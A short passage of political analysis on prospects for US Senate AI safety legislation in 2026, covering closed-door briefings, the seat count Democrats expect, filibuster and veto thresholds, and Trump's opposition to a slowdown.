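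Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the incoming majority considers AI's rapid growth a reason to act. Researchers may be able to study only part of the debate, because frames that persuade senators in private meetings leave no transcript to code. Hickok and Rotenberg complain that Chuck Schumer, the other candidate for leader, conducted much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors in 2023, and Sanders's September briefing was also due to be private.

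Even if many senators talk about safety, a safety law will need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. In September, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.
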